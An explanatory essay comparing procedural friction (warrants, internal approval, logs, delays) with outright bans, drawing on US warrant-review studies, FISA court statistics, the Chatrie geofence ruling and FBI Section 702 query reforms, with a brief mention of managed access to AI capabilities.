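# Procedural Friction and Outright Prohibition as Ways to Govern Dangerous Capabilities

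## What procedural friction is and how it differs from a ban

Procedural friction is a required step that makes each use of a permitted capability slower, more expensive or more visible. A detective who wants to listen to a suspect's calls must first persuade a judge. A nurse who opens a patient's file leaves a record of who opened it and when. In some American states, a handgun buyer must wait several days before collecting the gun. All these uses are lawful if the requirement is met. Under a prohibition, no procedure makes the use lawful. A private citizen, for example, cannot get a permit to keep nerve gas at home.

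The choice between procedural friction and a ban arises when a capability, meaning the power to do some particular thing such as locate a phone or culture a pathogen, is both useful and dangerous. *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (Ferguson, 2022) describes three options for a society whose police acquire a new surveillance technology: trust them with it, ban it, or regulate it through rules, audits and legal reforms. Friction is a form of regulation. A ban gives up a capability's benefits to prevent its misuse, while friction keeps the benefits and accepts some misuse. How much misuse remains depends on which would-be misusers the added effort deters.

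### The devices and their vocabulary

The most common forms of procedural friction are warrants, internal approval, logs and delays. A warrant is advance permission from a judge or magistrate, based on sworn facts, for a specific search or seizure. Internal approval is advance permission from someone in the user's own organisation, such as a supervisor who has to sign a request. Both depend on a gatekeeper, the person or body whose agreement the procedure requires. A log records who used a capability, when, and for what stated reason. Nobody has to agree to the use, but somebody may read the log later. A delay makes the user wait. Procedures often combine these forms; for example, an officer may write down a reason, a supervisor may sign it, and the system may store both.

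Procedures also go wrong in several ways. Erosion is the weakening of a procedure that people still formally follow, as when a supervisor signs every request without reading it. Bypass is reaching the same capability by a path the procedure does not cover. A break-glass exception, named after the pane in front of a fire alarm, lets a user skip approval in an emergency and justify it afterwards.

Under managed access, a company gives an AI capability only to users it has identified and vetted, and it monitors what they do. This control is less effective if someone else releases an open-weight model of similar ability, because anyone with the hardware can run the published parameters without the developer's permission. It is also less effective if a competitor trains a model on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

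### Price, liability and removal

Friction makes a capability more burdensome to use, but so do several other things. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, follows the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in sorting the forces that restrain behaviour into law, markets, social norms and structure, where structure means the physical and technical state of the world. All four work by imposing burdens, but they differ in when the burden falls and what the user gets in return for bearing it.

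A price is money that someone collects. It is a small burden for a rich buyer, who can pay for a thousand uses without telling anyone why. Friction takes time and attention and exposes the user to scrutiny, but it raises no revenue. Money can reduce it, since an agency can hire clerks to fill in its forms, but the forms still record who wanted what. A licence fee is therefore a price attached to friction, and a very high fee with a one-line application would work almost entirely as a price.

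Liability applies after the act. In Surden's example, a driver can exceed a speed limit and risk a fine later, whereas a limiter built into the car's computer stops the car from going faster than, say, 100 miles per hour. Surden calls the speed limit highly "violable" and the limiter barely violable. Procedural friction shares features of both. It comes before the act, as the limiter does, but people can ignore a procedure that exists only in a rulebook, and then only the threat of punishment enforces it. Software can enforce the procedure directly, for example by keeping a database locked until a second person enters a password, so that an employee cannot skip the step.

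Removal takes the capability away altogether. An agency cannot search a database that nobody compiled, even with a warrant. Removal's great advantage over a prohibition is that it does not depend on obedience, whereas a prohibition usually leaves the capability in place and forbids people to use it. But removal also eliminates every good use along with the bad ones, including any that people would have discovered later.

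### Where friction ends and a ban begins

Under these definitions, a user faces friction if there is a step they could actually complete, in time, after which their intended use would be lawful. Otherwise, they face a prohibition, whatever the statute calls it. Three awkward cases show how this test works.

Some laws forbid a technology except for listed purposes and with advance approval, as the European Union's rule on police use of live facial recognition in public places does. Under the test, such a law is a procedure for some uses and a prohibition for others. An officer looking for a kidnapped child can seek approval if that purpose is on the list, but an officer who wants to scan a crowd for shoplifters cannot, because no approval covers that purpose. How much the law prohibits therefore depends on how long the list is and how strictly the gatekeeper interprets it.

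A licence that anyone may apply for can still act as a ban if it takes too long to obtain. If the office takes ninety days to decide and a use is worthless after ten, the licence requirement effectively bans that use. For an applicant who can wait a year, the same requirement is ordinary friction. The delay has the same effect whether the office is understaffed or hostile to applicants. US export controls that affected two models from the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 raised the question of whether delay amounts to a ban for a product with a short commercial life.

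A conditional prohibition forbids a use until a stated condition is met, such as proof of adequate safeguards. Like friction, it allows for the possibility of permitted use. But friction applies to each use, and a user can satisfy it by making the required effort, whereas the condition in a conditional prohibition usually concerns the technology itself. If a city forbids facial recognition until an independent laboratory shows that its error rate is below one in a million, no officer can meet that condition by filling in a form. The rule works as a ban until the proof exists, and afterwards the city may have no restriction left unless the rule included one. The distinction is less clear when the condition is easy to meet. For example, a rule that forbids a product "until the maker has filed a safety report" amounts to a one-time licence.

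### Why effort limits use

Long before anyone designed procedures for databases, inconvenience prevented much of the same misuse. Surden calls such barriers latent structural constraints, meaning unintended difficulties that arise from the current state of technology and make some conduct too laborious to be common. A fence is an explicit structural constraint because its owner built it to keep people out, whereas a courthouse's paper files are a latent one. Court records have long contained bank details and social security numbers, and anybody could read them. But to find a particular person's details, a snoop had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for boxes of files and read through thousands of pages. Few people did, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. Courts then removed this protection, without any legislative vote, by putting searchable documents on public websites.

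Surden concludes that such protections are fragile, since any technology that makes the conduct easier removes them, often abruptly. They are also crude, because the trip to the courthouse discouraged the historian as much as the identity thief. A legislature that replaces a lost constraint with a legal one can target the conduct it wants to prevent more precisely. Surden sometimes describes structural constraints as close to binary, either blocking conduct or leaving it free. That fits the speed limiter better than the courthouse, where someone with a strong enough reason could always go and read the records.

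This graded quality is central to what Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, call obscurity, the idea that information is safe to the extent that it is hard to find or understand. They separate three aims behind worries about a surveillance society: that certain groups should never have certain information, that they should not use it in certain ways, and that getting or interpreting it should be harder. They say most arguments about government surveillance concern the third aim, keeping surveillance "hard but possible". Warrants do this by law and encryption does it by engineering. This approach assumes that people who lack the motive or the means will give up when a task takes effort, while those who want the result badly enough will carry on. Hartzog and Selinger accept that obscurity only makes discovery less likely and cannot guarantee protection against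 a determined and competent searcher.

"Hard but possible" describes the debate slightly less well than it once did. In 2015, Hartzog and Selinger wrote that concerns about surveillance were rarely about forbidding the government some kind of information outright. In 2022, Ferguson treated a ban as one of the main positions in the debate over facial recognition and predictive policing. The causal claim has held up better, and its best-known statement comes from a court case.

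In *US v. Jones* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether police conducted a search, in the constitutional sense, when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito observed in a separate opinion that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car constantly for four weeks would once have required a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense. The tracker made this kind of surveillance easy and cheap. Alito concluded that long-term GPS monitoring, in the investigation of most offences, intrudes on people's reasonable expectations of privacy.

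Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They started from an FBI agent's pay and benefits, about $131,000 for a year of 2,600 working hours, or $50 an hour. Following a car without being noticed takes about five cars with an agent in each, which comes to $250 in wages and $25 in running costs per hour. A radio "beeper" of the kind police used in the 1980s cuts the team to two agents in one car. A GPS device needs two agents for two hours, one to fit and later remove it while the other keeps watch, and then a service contract at about $40 a month. For phone tracking, they used the prices carriers charged police in 2009.

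| Method of tracking | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covert | $275.00 | $275.00 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 |
| GPS device wired to the car | $10.00 | $0.36 |
| Location service of one phone carrier (Sprint) | $1.25 | $0.04 |

Over the full 28 days, the five cars cost $184,800 and the GPS device $240, a ratio of 770 to one. These are rough sums, as Bankston and Soltani say, and they leave out equipment and the hours spent reading the results. Leaving out those hours makes the automated methods look too cheap, since they produce far more to read. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap. Bankston and Soltani propose that when a new technique costs a tenth or less of the old one, judges should treat its use as a search, so that constitutional protection replaces the obstacle that technology has removed.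 They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but it matches how the Supreme Court had sorted the cases. The beeper, which the Court had allowed on public roads, saved a little over half the cost of a covert tail, while the GPS device saved nearly all of it.

Fourteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) relied on Alito's remark when it held that police conduct a search if they obtain a person's phone location history from Google, even for two hours. Alito dissented, partly on the ground that two hours was too short. The case concerned a geofence warrant, a demand for data on every phone that was near a given place at a given time. Google received its first such warrant in 2016. According to figures the Court cites, it received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Part of that growth came from police forces hearing about the technique.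 But each request came with a warrant, so the paperwork was light enough, relative to the value of the data, for police to do it thousands of times a year.

### A simple model of the decision

The reasoning so far fits into one line. Let *V* be the value of a use to the person considering it, *e* the effort it takes, *p* the chance of a sanction and *S* the size of that sanction, all in the same units. The person goes ahead when

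*V* > *e* + *p* × *S*.

The last term comes from the economist Gary Becker's analysis of crime, which Surden uses to explain how law deters. The chance *p* is the probability that someone detects the violation multiplied by the probability that a conviction follows. For a lawful use, *p* is close to zero, so effort is the only deterrent.

Suppose tracking a suspect's car for 28 days is worth $250,000 to a police force in a murder case, $5,000 in a case against a burglary ring, and $600 when a detective has only a hunch. These values are invented, but the tracking costs that follow are from Bankston and Soltani. Tracking with five cars costs $184,800, so the force tracks only the murder suspect. Tracking with a GPS device costs $240, so the force tracks all three. If a legislature then requires a warrant, and the application takes ten hours of an officer's time, or $500, the total rises to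 $740. The force still tracks the suspects in the murder and burglary cases, but no longer tracks the one it has only a hunch about.

The warrant has restored very little of the old obstacle. To bring the cost back to $184,800 by paperwork alone, the application would have to take nearly 3,700 hours. No legislature would demand that, and such a requirement would amount to a prohibition in every case that couldn't wait. Procedure can therefore rarely replace a lost structural constraint through effort alone, and needs one of its other effects. A gatekeeper may refuse requests, and if only a fraction *q* succeed, the expected value of asking falls from *V* to *q* × *V*. A record may also raise *p*, because an investigator can use it to decide where to look.

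The same inequality applies to a prohibition. A ban closes the lawful route, so anyone who still wants the use faces the expected penalty, *p* × *S*. If detection is unlikely, the ban may stop fewer uses than its wording suggests. For official users, a ban also tends to lower *V*, because a police force gains little from a month of tracking data that it can't show to a court.

The model leaves out parts of how people behave. People misjudge small probabilities, many obey a rule because it is the rule, and an office that has filled in a form five hundred times no longer finds it a burden. But the inequality is enough to show a difficulty that would remain even if everyone calculated perfectly.

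### What friction screens out

Requiring effort removes the uses that users value least, such as the hunch in the example. Whether that was a good result depends on how much harm the hunch would have done, which *V* does not measure.

Economists know the sorting effect from welfare policy, where it can be useful. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) asked how a government can get money to people who need it when it cannot observe need directly. One of their answers is to impose ordeals, which are burdens that applicants must bear to qualify and that benefit nobody. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples in health care. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units of welfare to one eligible person and 10 to another. An ordeal that takes 11 units from each applicant will deter the second person, while the first still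 gains 89 by applying. The benefit then goes to the person who needs it more, even though the government cannot observe need directly.

An ordeal works because it sorts applicants by how much they value the benefit, which is close to what the government wants to sort by. Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition is that the restriction must burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients. That condition can fail even in welfare. Hanna, Alatas and colleagues (2012), in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, point out that time spent applying costs a rich person more money, yet it may reduce a poor person's well-being more. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found such a failure in American disability insurance. When the Social Security Administration closed field offices, which help people with their applications, the number of applications in the surrounding areas fell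 by 10 per cent and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 per cent. If 500 of every 1,000 applicants would have qualified, the closures would turn away 100 applicants, 80 of whom the programme was meant for. Applicants with little education were among the hardest hit. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the type of model Nichols and Zeckhauser used gives this opposite result if the burden falls hardest on the less able, as it may when a form is hard to understand.

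The gap between value and harm can be even wider with a dangerous capability. Suppose an officer in the same police force wants to track a former partner, values a month of tracking at $3,000, and can pass the partner off as a suspect in the warrant application. The effort is worth $740, as it is for everyone else. If the chance of exposure is 1 per cent and the sanction, a lost career, is worth $100,000, the expected sanction is $1,000. The total of $1,740 is less than $3,000, so the officer goes ahead. The same procedure that stopped a detective with a weak but honest theory therefore fails to stop this officer. More paperwork would at first deter more honest uses without deterring the officer, who gives up only when the effort reaches $2,000. By then, every honest use worth less than $2,000 has been deterred too.

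Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition suggests that a better step would burden an honest user lightly and a dishonest one heavily. A written reason does this if somebody checks it. The honest detective with the burglary case spends a minute on it, while the officer has to file a lie under a name and a date, where a reviewer may find it. If review raises the chance of exposure, *p*, from 1 per cent to 5, the officer's expected sanction rises to $5,000 and the tracking is no longer worth it. The gain comes entirely from the increase in *p*, so it disappears if no one reads the file.

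Deterrence also disappears for a user who has no career to lose, is beyond the reach of any court, or does not expect to survive the act. For such a person, *p* × *S* is close to zero however good the records are. Waiting and form-filling will stop that user only if the motive is weak. Stopping a strongly motivated user requires a gatekeeper who reviews the request and refuses it.

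## Warrants: permission from an independent judge

A warrant requirement gives someone outside the police the power to refuse a search. A police supervisor shares the officer's caseload and wants the case solved, while a judge is supposed to have no stake in the result. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1948 that the Fourth Amendment, which governs searches under the US Constitution, protects people by having a "neutral and detached magistrate" draw the inferences from the evidence. The requirement limits searches only if magistrates examine the evidence, or if officers expect them to and so don't submit weak requests.

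### From sworn facts to a search

An officer who wants a warrant writes an affidavit, a sworn statement that names the place, person or object to search, lists the items sought and gives the facts behind the request. The judge then decides whether those facts amount to probable cause, which means roughly that a prudent person would believe that someone has committed a crime and that the search will find evidence of it. A hunch is not enough, but US courts have declined to set a numerical threshold. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest study of American warrants, cites a 1982 survey in which 166 judges put probable cause at about 45 per cent certainty on average, with answers ranging from 10 to 90 per cent.

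The warrant must also be particular, so that the search goes no further than the facts justify. If an affidavit shows only that a large stolen television is probably in a house, the warrant cannot let officers look through small drawers.

The judge hears only the officer's side, because a suspect who knew about the application could hide the evidence. The judge therefore depends on the officer's oath. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, used a warrant to break down Breonna Taylor's door and then shot her dead. As de Figueiredo and colleagues recount, later investigations found that officers had lied to get the warrant, and the judge had reportedly signed five warrants of this kind within twelve minutes.

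If a search leads to a prosecution, the defendant can ask the trial judge to suppress the evidence, or keep it out of the trial. This seldom works. In 7,500 cases from nine counties in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania, defendants tried to suppress physical evidence in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and succeeded in 0.69 per cent, or about 50 cases. Under the good-faith exception, prosecutors can use evidence from a defective warrant if the police relied on it honestly. People the police search but never charge have no trial at which to object. They can sue, but very few do. The judges who sign warrants seldom hear what the searches found, so they have little chance to learn which kinds of affidavit tend to be wrong.

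Later challenges therefore add little to the expected sanction in the earlier inequality, so most of a warrant's restraining effect must come from the effort of applying and the chance that the judge refuses.

### The Utah records

In Utah, officers apply for warrants through a website, where they choose a template and fill in the facts. The system alerts the judge on call by email, pager or text message, then records to the second when the judge opens the application and when the judge decides. The opening time is needed to separate how long an application waits from how long the judge spends on it, and De Figueiredo and colleagues know of no other state that records it. They obtained these records for 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The time from opening to decision is an upper limit on how long the judge spent reviewing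 the application, since it also includes clicking through the system, issuing the warrant and any interruptions.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median time (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 |

Judges who saw early results suggested innocent explanations for the short approval times, and the researchers tested them. Requests to take blood from suspected drunk drivers are nearly identical to one another, and they are urgent because the body breaks down the alcohol. Leaving out these requests raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Counting only first submissions raised it by three seconds, and leaving out affidavits that closely resembled others lowered it slightly.

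De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved affidavits or did not read them in full. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so an ordinary reader would need about four minutes for the median affidavit, which has 979 words. Judges probably read legal documents faster, and they can skip the standard wording and the officer's career summary. When the researchers used a language model to extract only the facts, the median fell to 465 words, which an ordinary reader can finish in two minutes. A typical approval therefore leaves enough time to read the facts once, with less than a minute to think about them and issue the warrant.

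The fastest approvals are harder to defend. The researchers separately examined 1,863 warrants that judges approved within a minute, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. The median review took 43 seconds and the median statement of facts had 438 words. That is about 600 words a minute, a speed at which people scan for keywords. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an affidavit that used nearly 2,700 words to justify entering a home at night without knocking. Across all approvals, an affidavit's length had almost no correlation with the time spent reviewing it (0.07, where 1 is a perfect correlation). After the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, districts and types of case, an extra 600 words was associated with about one extra minute of review, which is again scanning speed.

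Fast reading matters if it lets bad warrants through. The researchers read 231 approved warrants chosen at random and found, as they had expected, that most were justified and several were not. One judge allowed officers to take DNA from two people because of a stolen gun under a car seat, although the affidavit included no explanation of what the DNA would show. Among the one-minute approvals, the researchers found a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector, with no owner or place named. The judge spent 39 seconds on it. The mistake was probably harmless, but the warrant's wording allowed the police to take any phone that fitted the description.

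Judges approved 90 per cent of applications at first submission and denied 6 per cent, and officers withdrew the other 4 per cent. Excluding withdrawals, the first-time approval rate was 93 per cent. Officers could revise and resubmit applications, and they submitted one seventeen times. Judges eventually approved 98 per cent of applications excluding withdrawals, or 97 per cent including them.

Judges varied widely around these averages. Some approved nearly every application, while others in the same district approved less than 80 per cent. In one district, the slowest judge typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Former prosecutors approved fewer applications than other judges, which surprised the researchers. Police officers said in interviews that they knew which judges to avoid and sometimes held an application until a friendlier judge came on duty.

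If judges in a district receive similar applications, gaps this wide mean that some judges approve searches that others would refuse, and at least one group is applying the standard wrongly. The officers' habit of waiting supports this conclusion, because it should send the weakest applications to the most lenient judges, who still approve nearly all of them. Part of the spread may be due to chance, though, because the comparison includes judges with little more than 30 decisions, for whom three denials move the rate by almost ten points. The researchers also had to infer from duty rotas which judge had issued each denial.

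### Earlier studies

Judges were reviewing warrant applications quickly before the software existed. Richard Van Duizend and colleagues observed 84 warrant proceedings for *The Search Warrant Process* (1985). The median proceeding took two minutes and twelve seconds, and 65 per cent were over in about two and a half minutes. That is faster than in Utah, even though having an observer in the room gave the judges a reason to be thorough.

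A San Diego project examined the content of nearly 250 drug warrants from 1998 and found stock phrases where specific facts should have been. A handful of judges had approved the vast majority of the warrants. In 2018, the *Salt Lake Tribune* reported on 844 Utah warrants from a single month and accused judges of haste. The report prompted de Figueiredo and colleagues to begin their own study.

Utah's judges may be more hurried than most, because the state has about five trial judges per 100,000 people, half the national average. But weak warrants are unlikely to be peculiar to Utah, since the San Diego project and a federal investigation of the Louisville police also found them. Maximo Langer, a law professor who reviewed the Utah study for Jotwell in December 2025, also thinks other places probably share Utah's problems.

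### What a 98 per cent approval rate means

A judge who approves 98 per cent of requests may still prevent many searches, because officers choose which requests to submit. In an invented example, detectives in a county consider 1,000 searches a year, of which 600 are well founded. If the judge is strict, the detectives learn the standard, submit only the 600 and get 588 approved. If the judge signs almost anything, they submit all 1,000 and get 980 approved. The approval rate is 98 per cent in both cases, but the strict judge has prevented 412 searches and the lax one 20.

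Officers have reasons to screen their own requests. They want a quick answer, and their careers may suffer if a court later throws out their evidence. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that such screening may explain much of the approval rate. They also acknowledge that nobody knows what share of the 33,465 applications deserved approval or how long a proper review takes. They could not read the denied applications because the state does not keep them for long.

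The review times are better evidence than the approval rate. They show that many judges would miss a subtle defect, and the random samples contain defects that judges did miss. They also matter for self-screening, because officers who know that a judge often signs within a minute have less reason to drop a weak request. But none of this evidence measures how many searches officers considered and never requested.

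Comparing the number of searches before and after a warrant rule takes effect would be a better test of whether judges restrain the police. If judges are strict, or officers expect them to be, the number of searches should fall and a larger share should find what the police were looking for. If judges rubber-stamp requests, the police should keep searching at nearly the old rate. This test could be run in Utah, which began in 2019 to require warrants for data held by email, phone, search and social media companies. The warrant system's records wouldn't be enough, because they don't include requests that police made without a warrant.

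The share of searches that succeed is useful even without a before-and-after comparison, and de Figueiredo and colleagues are now studying it. Courts could also have a second judge decide a random sample of applications without seeing the first decision. If the second judge refused many that the first had approved, self-screening could not fully explain the high approval rate.

### What electronic applications removed

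Before electronic systems, an officer typically had to write the application, travel to a courthouse, meet a judge and answer questions. Pearl (2025) argues in *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* that this inconvenience was useful, because officers did not make the trip unless they were fairly sure of their evidence. Now they can apply from anywhere with a phone signal, and the judge may never speak to them. In terms of the earlier model, *e* has fallen sharply while the chance of approval has stayed close to one, so a weak application is now worth submitting.

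Pearl reports that judges approve over 98 per cent of electronic applications, compared with 92 per cent of traditional ones. If easier filing brings in weaker applications, a judge with a constant standard should refuse more of them, so a higher approval rate would suggest that standards have slipped. But the comparison is sensitive to how applications are counted. The approval rate in Utah's electronic system is 93 or 98 per cent depending on whether resubmissions count, a difference almost as large as the one Pearl reports. Routine requests may also explain some of the higher rate. About a fifth of Utah's approved warrants were for drunk-driving cases, where applications usually follow a template.

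Warrant applications in Utah grew from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020. De Figueiredo and colleagues think easier filing is one cause, along with the growth of digital evidence and the few companies that now hold so much of it. The system had been running since 2008, so its introduction can hardly explain a surge a decade later. The 2019 law also required warrants for some requests that had not needed them before.

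More applications can even mean better protection. Utah adopted electronic warrants after its Supreme Court excused the police for taking a driver's blood without a warrant because the alcohol would have disappeared before they could get one. A faster procedure removes that excuse. Whether a case can wait therefore depends partly on how long a warrant takes. This makes it too simple to object, as Pearl does, that electronic warrants serve only cases that can wait because police need no warrant in a real emergency.

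At a minimum, Pearl would require officers to speak with the judge by phone or video. The conversation would take a few minutes, and a dishonest officer would have to lie to a judge who can ask follow-up questions. The benefit may be modest, since the proceedings timed in the 1985 study lasted only about two minutes.

### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's approval rate depends heavily on what people count. The court's eleven federal judges decide whether the government may wiretap or search foreign powers and their agents inside the United States, along with some Americans abroad. For an individual wiretap order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that a foreign power or agent uses the phone, account or other facility to be wiretapped. The court can appoint outside experts to argue for privacy, which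 an on-call judge in Utah cannot easily do. Since 2024, applicants must also certify that they have disclosed any facts that might count against their application.

The court issued 352 orders on such applications in 2023, 342 in 2024 and 278 in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. According to the courts' own breakdown for wiretaps and physical searches in 2025, relayed by the Justice Department, judges granted 157 of 257 proposed applications, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. If only full denials count as refusals, the approval rate is about 99 per cent, higher than Utah's, but judges modified or partly denied another 97 applications, or 38 per cent. The department also gives its own count, in which the court modified only eight applications, but that count covers only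 final, filed applications for electronic surveillance and so leaves out most of the judges' corrections.

Two denials from 2025 are public. On 28 January, the court refused an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the facilities it wanted to monitor. On 20 February, the court refused to let the government add drug trafficking to the categories of intelligence collected under a programme called Section 702. The court approves these categories for up to a year, and agencies choose the individual foreign targets abroad. The judges found that the rules for the National Security Agency and the CIA did not clearly limit the use of information about Americans to what was necessary. The government amended the rules, and the court approved them on 9 April.

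The February refusal delayed the programme by seven weeks and improved its rules, but in an approval rate it would count only as one denial and one approval. The court's individual orders also cover only a small part of the surveillance it oversees. ODNI estimates that they reached 606 targets in 2025, compared with 349,823 under Section 702. No judge approves each Section 702 target, and FBI staff need only internal approval to search the collected data for information about an American.

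### Phone location data after Chatrie

A judge's standards matter only where the law requires a warrant, and the U.S. Supreme Court has recently broadened that requirement. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a phone's location records from a mobile carrier. On 29 June 2026, it voted six to three to extend that rule to the two hours of Google data in *Chatrie*.

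After someone robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for data on phones within 150 metres of it. Google gave them increasingly detailed data on a shrinking group of users, until they had three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Citing the third-party doctrine, the government argued that Chatrie had no claim to privacy in location data he had chosen to share with Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the majority doubted he had chosen freely, since Google had not described in detail how much it would collect and had suggested that phones might not work correctly without the location feature. The majority reasoned that people carry smartphones to use the apps on them and do not give up their constitutional rights by accepting the terms.

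Police will therefore normally need a warrant for such data, but the Court did not decide what makes one valid. It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was specific enough and had probable cause behind each step. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled the warrant invalid because no judge supervised the later steps, in which Google and the police decided whose data to examine more closely. The trial judge had also found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. NC Criminal Law expects that exception to defeat Chatrie's challenge again.

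Google has done more than the ruling to end this kind of search of its records. It now stores location history on users' phones instead of its servers, so it would have no history to hand over if police came with a warrant. Many other apps still send location data to their makers' servers, and the ruling should normally require police to get a warrant before demanding it. The ruling does not settle whether police need a warrant to find out who typed a particular phrase into a search engine. It also applies to data that police demand from a company, but agencies can buy location data from brokers instead.

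## Internal approval and written reasons

Internal approval is quicker than a warrant, and a colleague often understands the work better than a judge, but lacks a judge's independence. The most detailed evidence on internal approval and written reasons comes from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Between 2019 and 2024, it added a series of rules to one kind of search, while officials outside the bureau checked samples of the searches and later all of those labelled as being about Americans.

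### The database

The searches cover messages that intelligence agencies collect under Section 702, the surveillance programme aimed at foreigners abroad. When one of those targets emails someone in Chicago, the agencies collect that message. The FBI receives messages only for targets relevant to its full national security investigations, about 3 per cent of all targets in 2025 according to ODNI. An FBI employee can search these messages for an American's name, phone number or email address and read the results, though the FBI would need a court order to wiretap the same person.

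Between 1,500 and 2,500 employees searched the data in the year to April 2025, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Congress ordered the review from the Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Justice (DOJ). Each search must meet a standard that the surveillance court reviews every year. The employee must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make it reasonably likely the search will find some, and choose search terms that return little else. This standard is lower than probable cause because the facts need not suggest that the American did anything wrong.

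From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers who reviewed the searches found a growing number that failed the standard. Many came from batch jobs, in which an employee gives a single reason for running a long list of terms, so one bad decision can produce thousands of improper searches. In 2018, the surveillance court held that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court also noted that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) required their staff to write down a reason for each search about an American, while the FBI did not.

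### The rules, in order

In 2019, the FBI began requiring written reasons for opening Section 702 messages that turned up in a search about an American. The software hid the messages until the employee gave a reason, which could be picked from a drop-down list of common situations. In September 2021, the court doubted that choosing from a menu produced the statement of facts the rule required. That autumn, the FBI replaced the menu with an empty text box. Some employees still found ways to open the messages without filling it in, so in September 2023 the FBI made them write the reason before running the search.

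The menu had not prevented some abuses. In 2020 and 2021, while the written-reason rule was in force, employees ran improper searches on people arrested around the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Some employees searched Section 702 messages without knowing it. Until mid-2021, a search across the FBI's systems included these messages unless the employee opted out. The designers had chosen this default so that nobody would miss a threat. In June and August 2021, the FBI reversed the default, so employees had to opt in.

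Also in June 2021, the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for batch jobs of 100 or more searches, and in September 2023 it extended the rule to all batch jobs. From March 2022, employees needed approval from the Deputy Director, the FBI's second-highest official, to search for a politician or a journalist.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which Congress passed in April 2024, wrote most of these rules into law. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about an American in advance, with an exception for threats to life. The FBI lets only lawyers give this approval. The employee fills in a form, a lawyer signs it, and the employee must enter the lawyer's name and the date of approval into the software before the search will run.

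The same law required the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI labels as about an American. The FBI's own auditors also check these searches.

Penalties for improper searches began in June 2023. An employee who negligently runs an improper search loses access until they have retrained. After a second case within two years, a lawyer must approve all of that employee's searches for at least two weeks, and after a third, a senior official decides whether the employee should have access. Suspected deliberate or reckless misuse goes to the division that handles discipline. The 2024 law extended the penalties to people who approve improper searches.

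### How far the searches fell

The government used to count every search, so ten searches for one phone number counted as ten. It now counts each distinct term once a year. The older figures below come from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, in which analysts at the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group, argue for a warrant requirement. The newer ones come from ODNI. Each year runs from December to November.

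| Year | Every search counted | Each distinct term counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | No comparable figure | 57,094 |
| 2024 | No comparable figure | 5,518 |
| 2025 | No comparable figure | 7,413 |

Comparing 3.4 million with 5,518, as people sometimes do, mixes the two counting methods. Just Security describes the newer figure as roughly the number of Americans searched for, but the figure is probably higher than the number of people. ODNI explains that one person may have a name, a passport number and several email addresses, each of which counts separately. Batch jobs inflate the figure further, because the FBI counts all 50 terms in a batch of 50 even if only one concerns an American.

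2021 is also a poor baseline for measuring the fall, because most of that year's increase over 2020 came from batch jobs in a single investigation into foreign hackers' attempts to compromise American infrastructure. The de-duplicated count for 2020 was 852,894. The 2022 count was 96 per cent lower than the 2021 count, but 86 per cent lower than the 2020 count.

Most of the later fall, from 57,094 to 5,518, must have come before the 2024 law required lawyers to approve every search. The law took effect on 20 April, more than four months into the counting year. At the average pace of 2023, the FBI would have searched for about 22,000 terms by then, four times the actual total for the whole year. The changes of 2023 are more likely causes, starting with penalties in June. In September, the FBI extended lawyers' approval to all batch jobs, made employees write their reasons before searching,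 and removed the data from a tool that searched many databases at once.

The count rose by 34 per cent in 2025, which ODNI calls a slight increase. The FBI also reported 3,486 approved searches in batch jobs that year. That figure may include duplicates, but it suggests that a few large jobs can now change the annual total considerably.

### What the Inspector General credited

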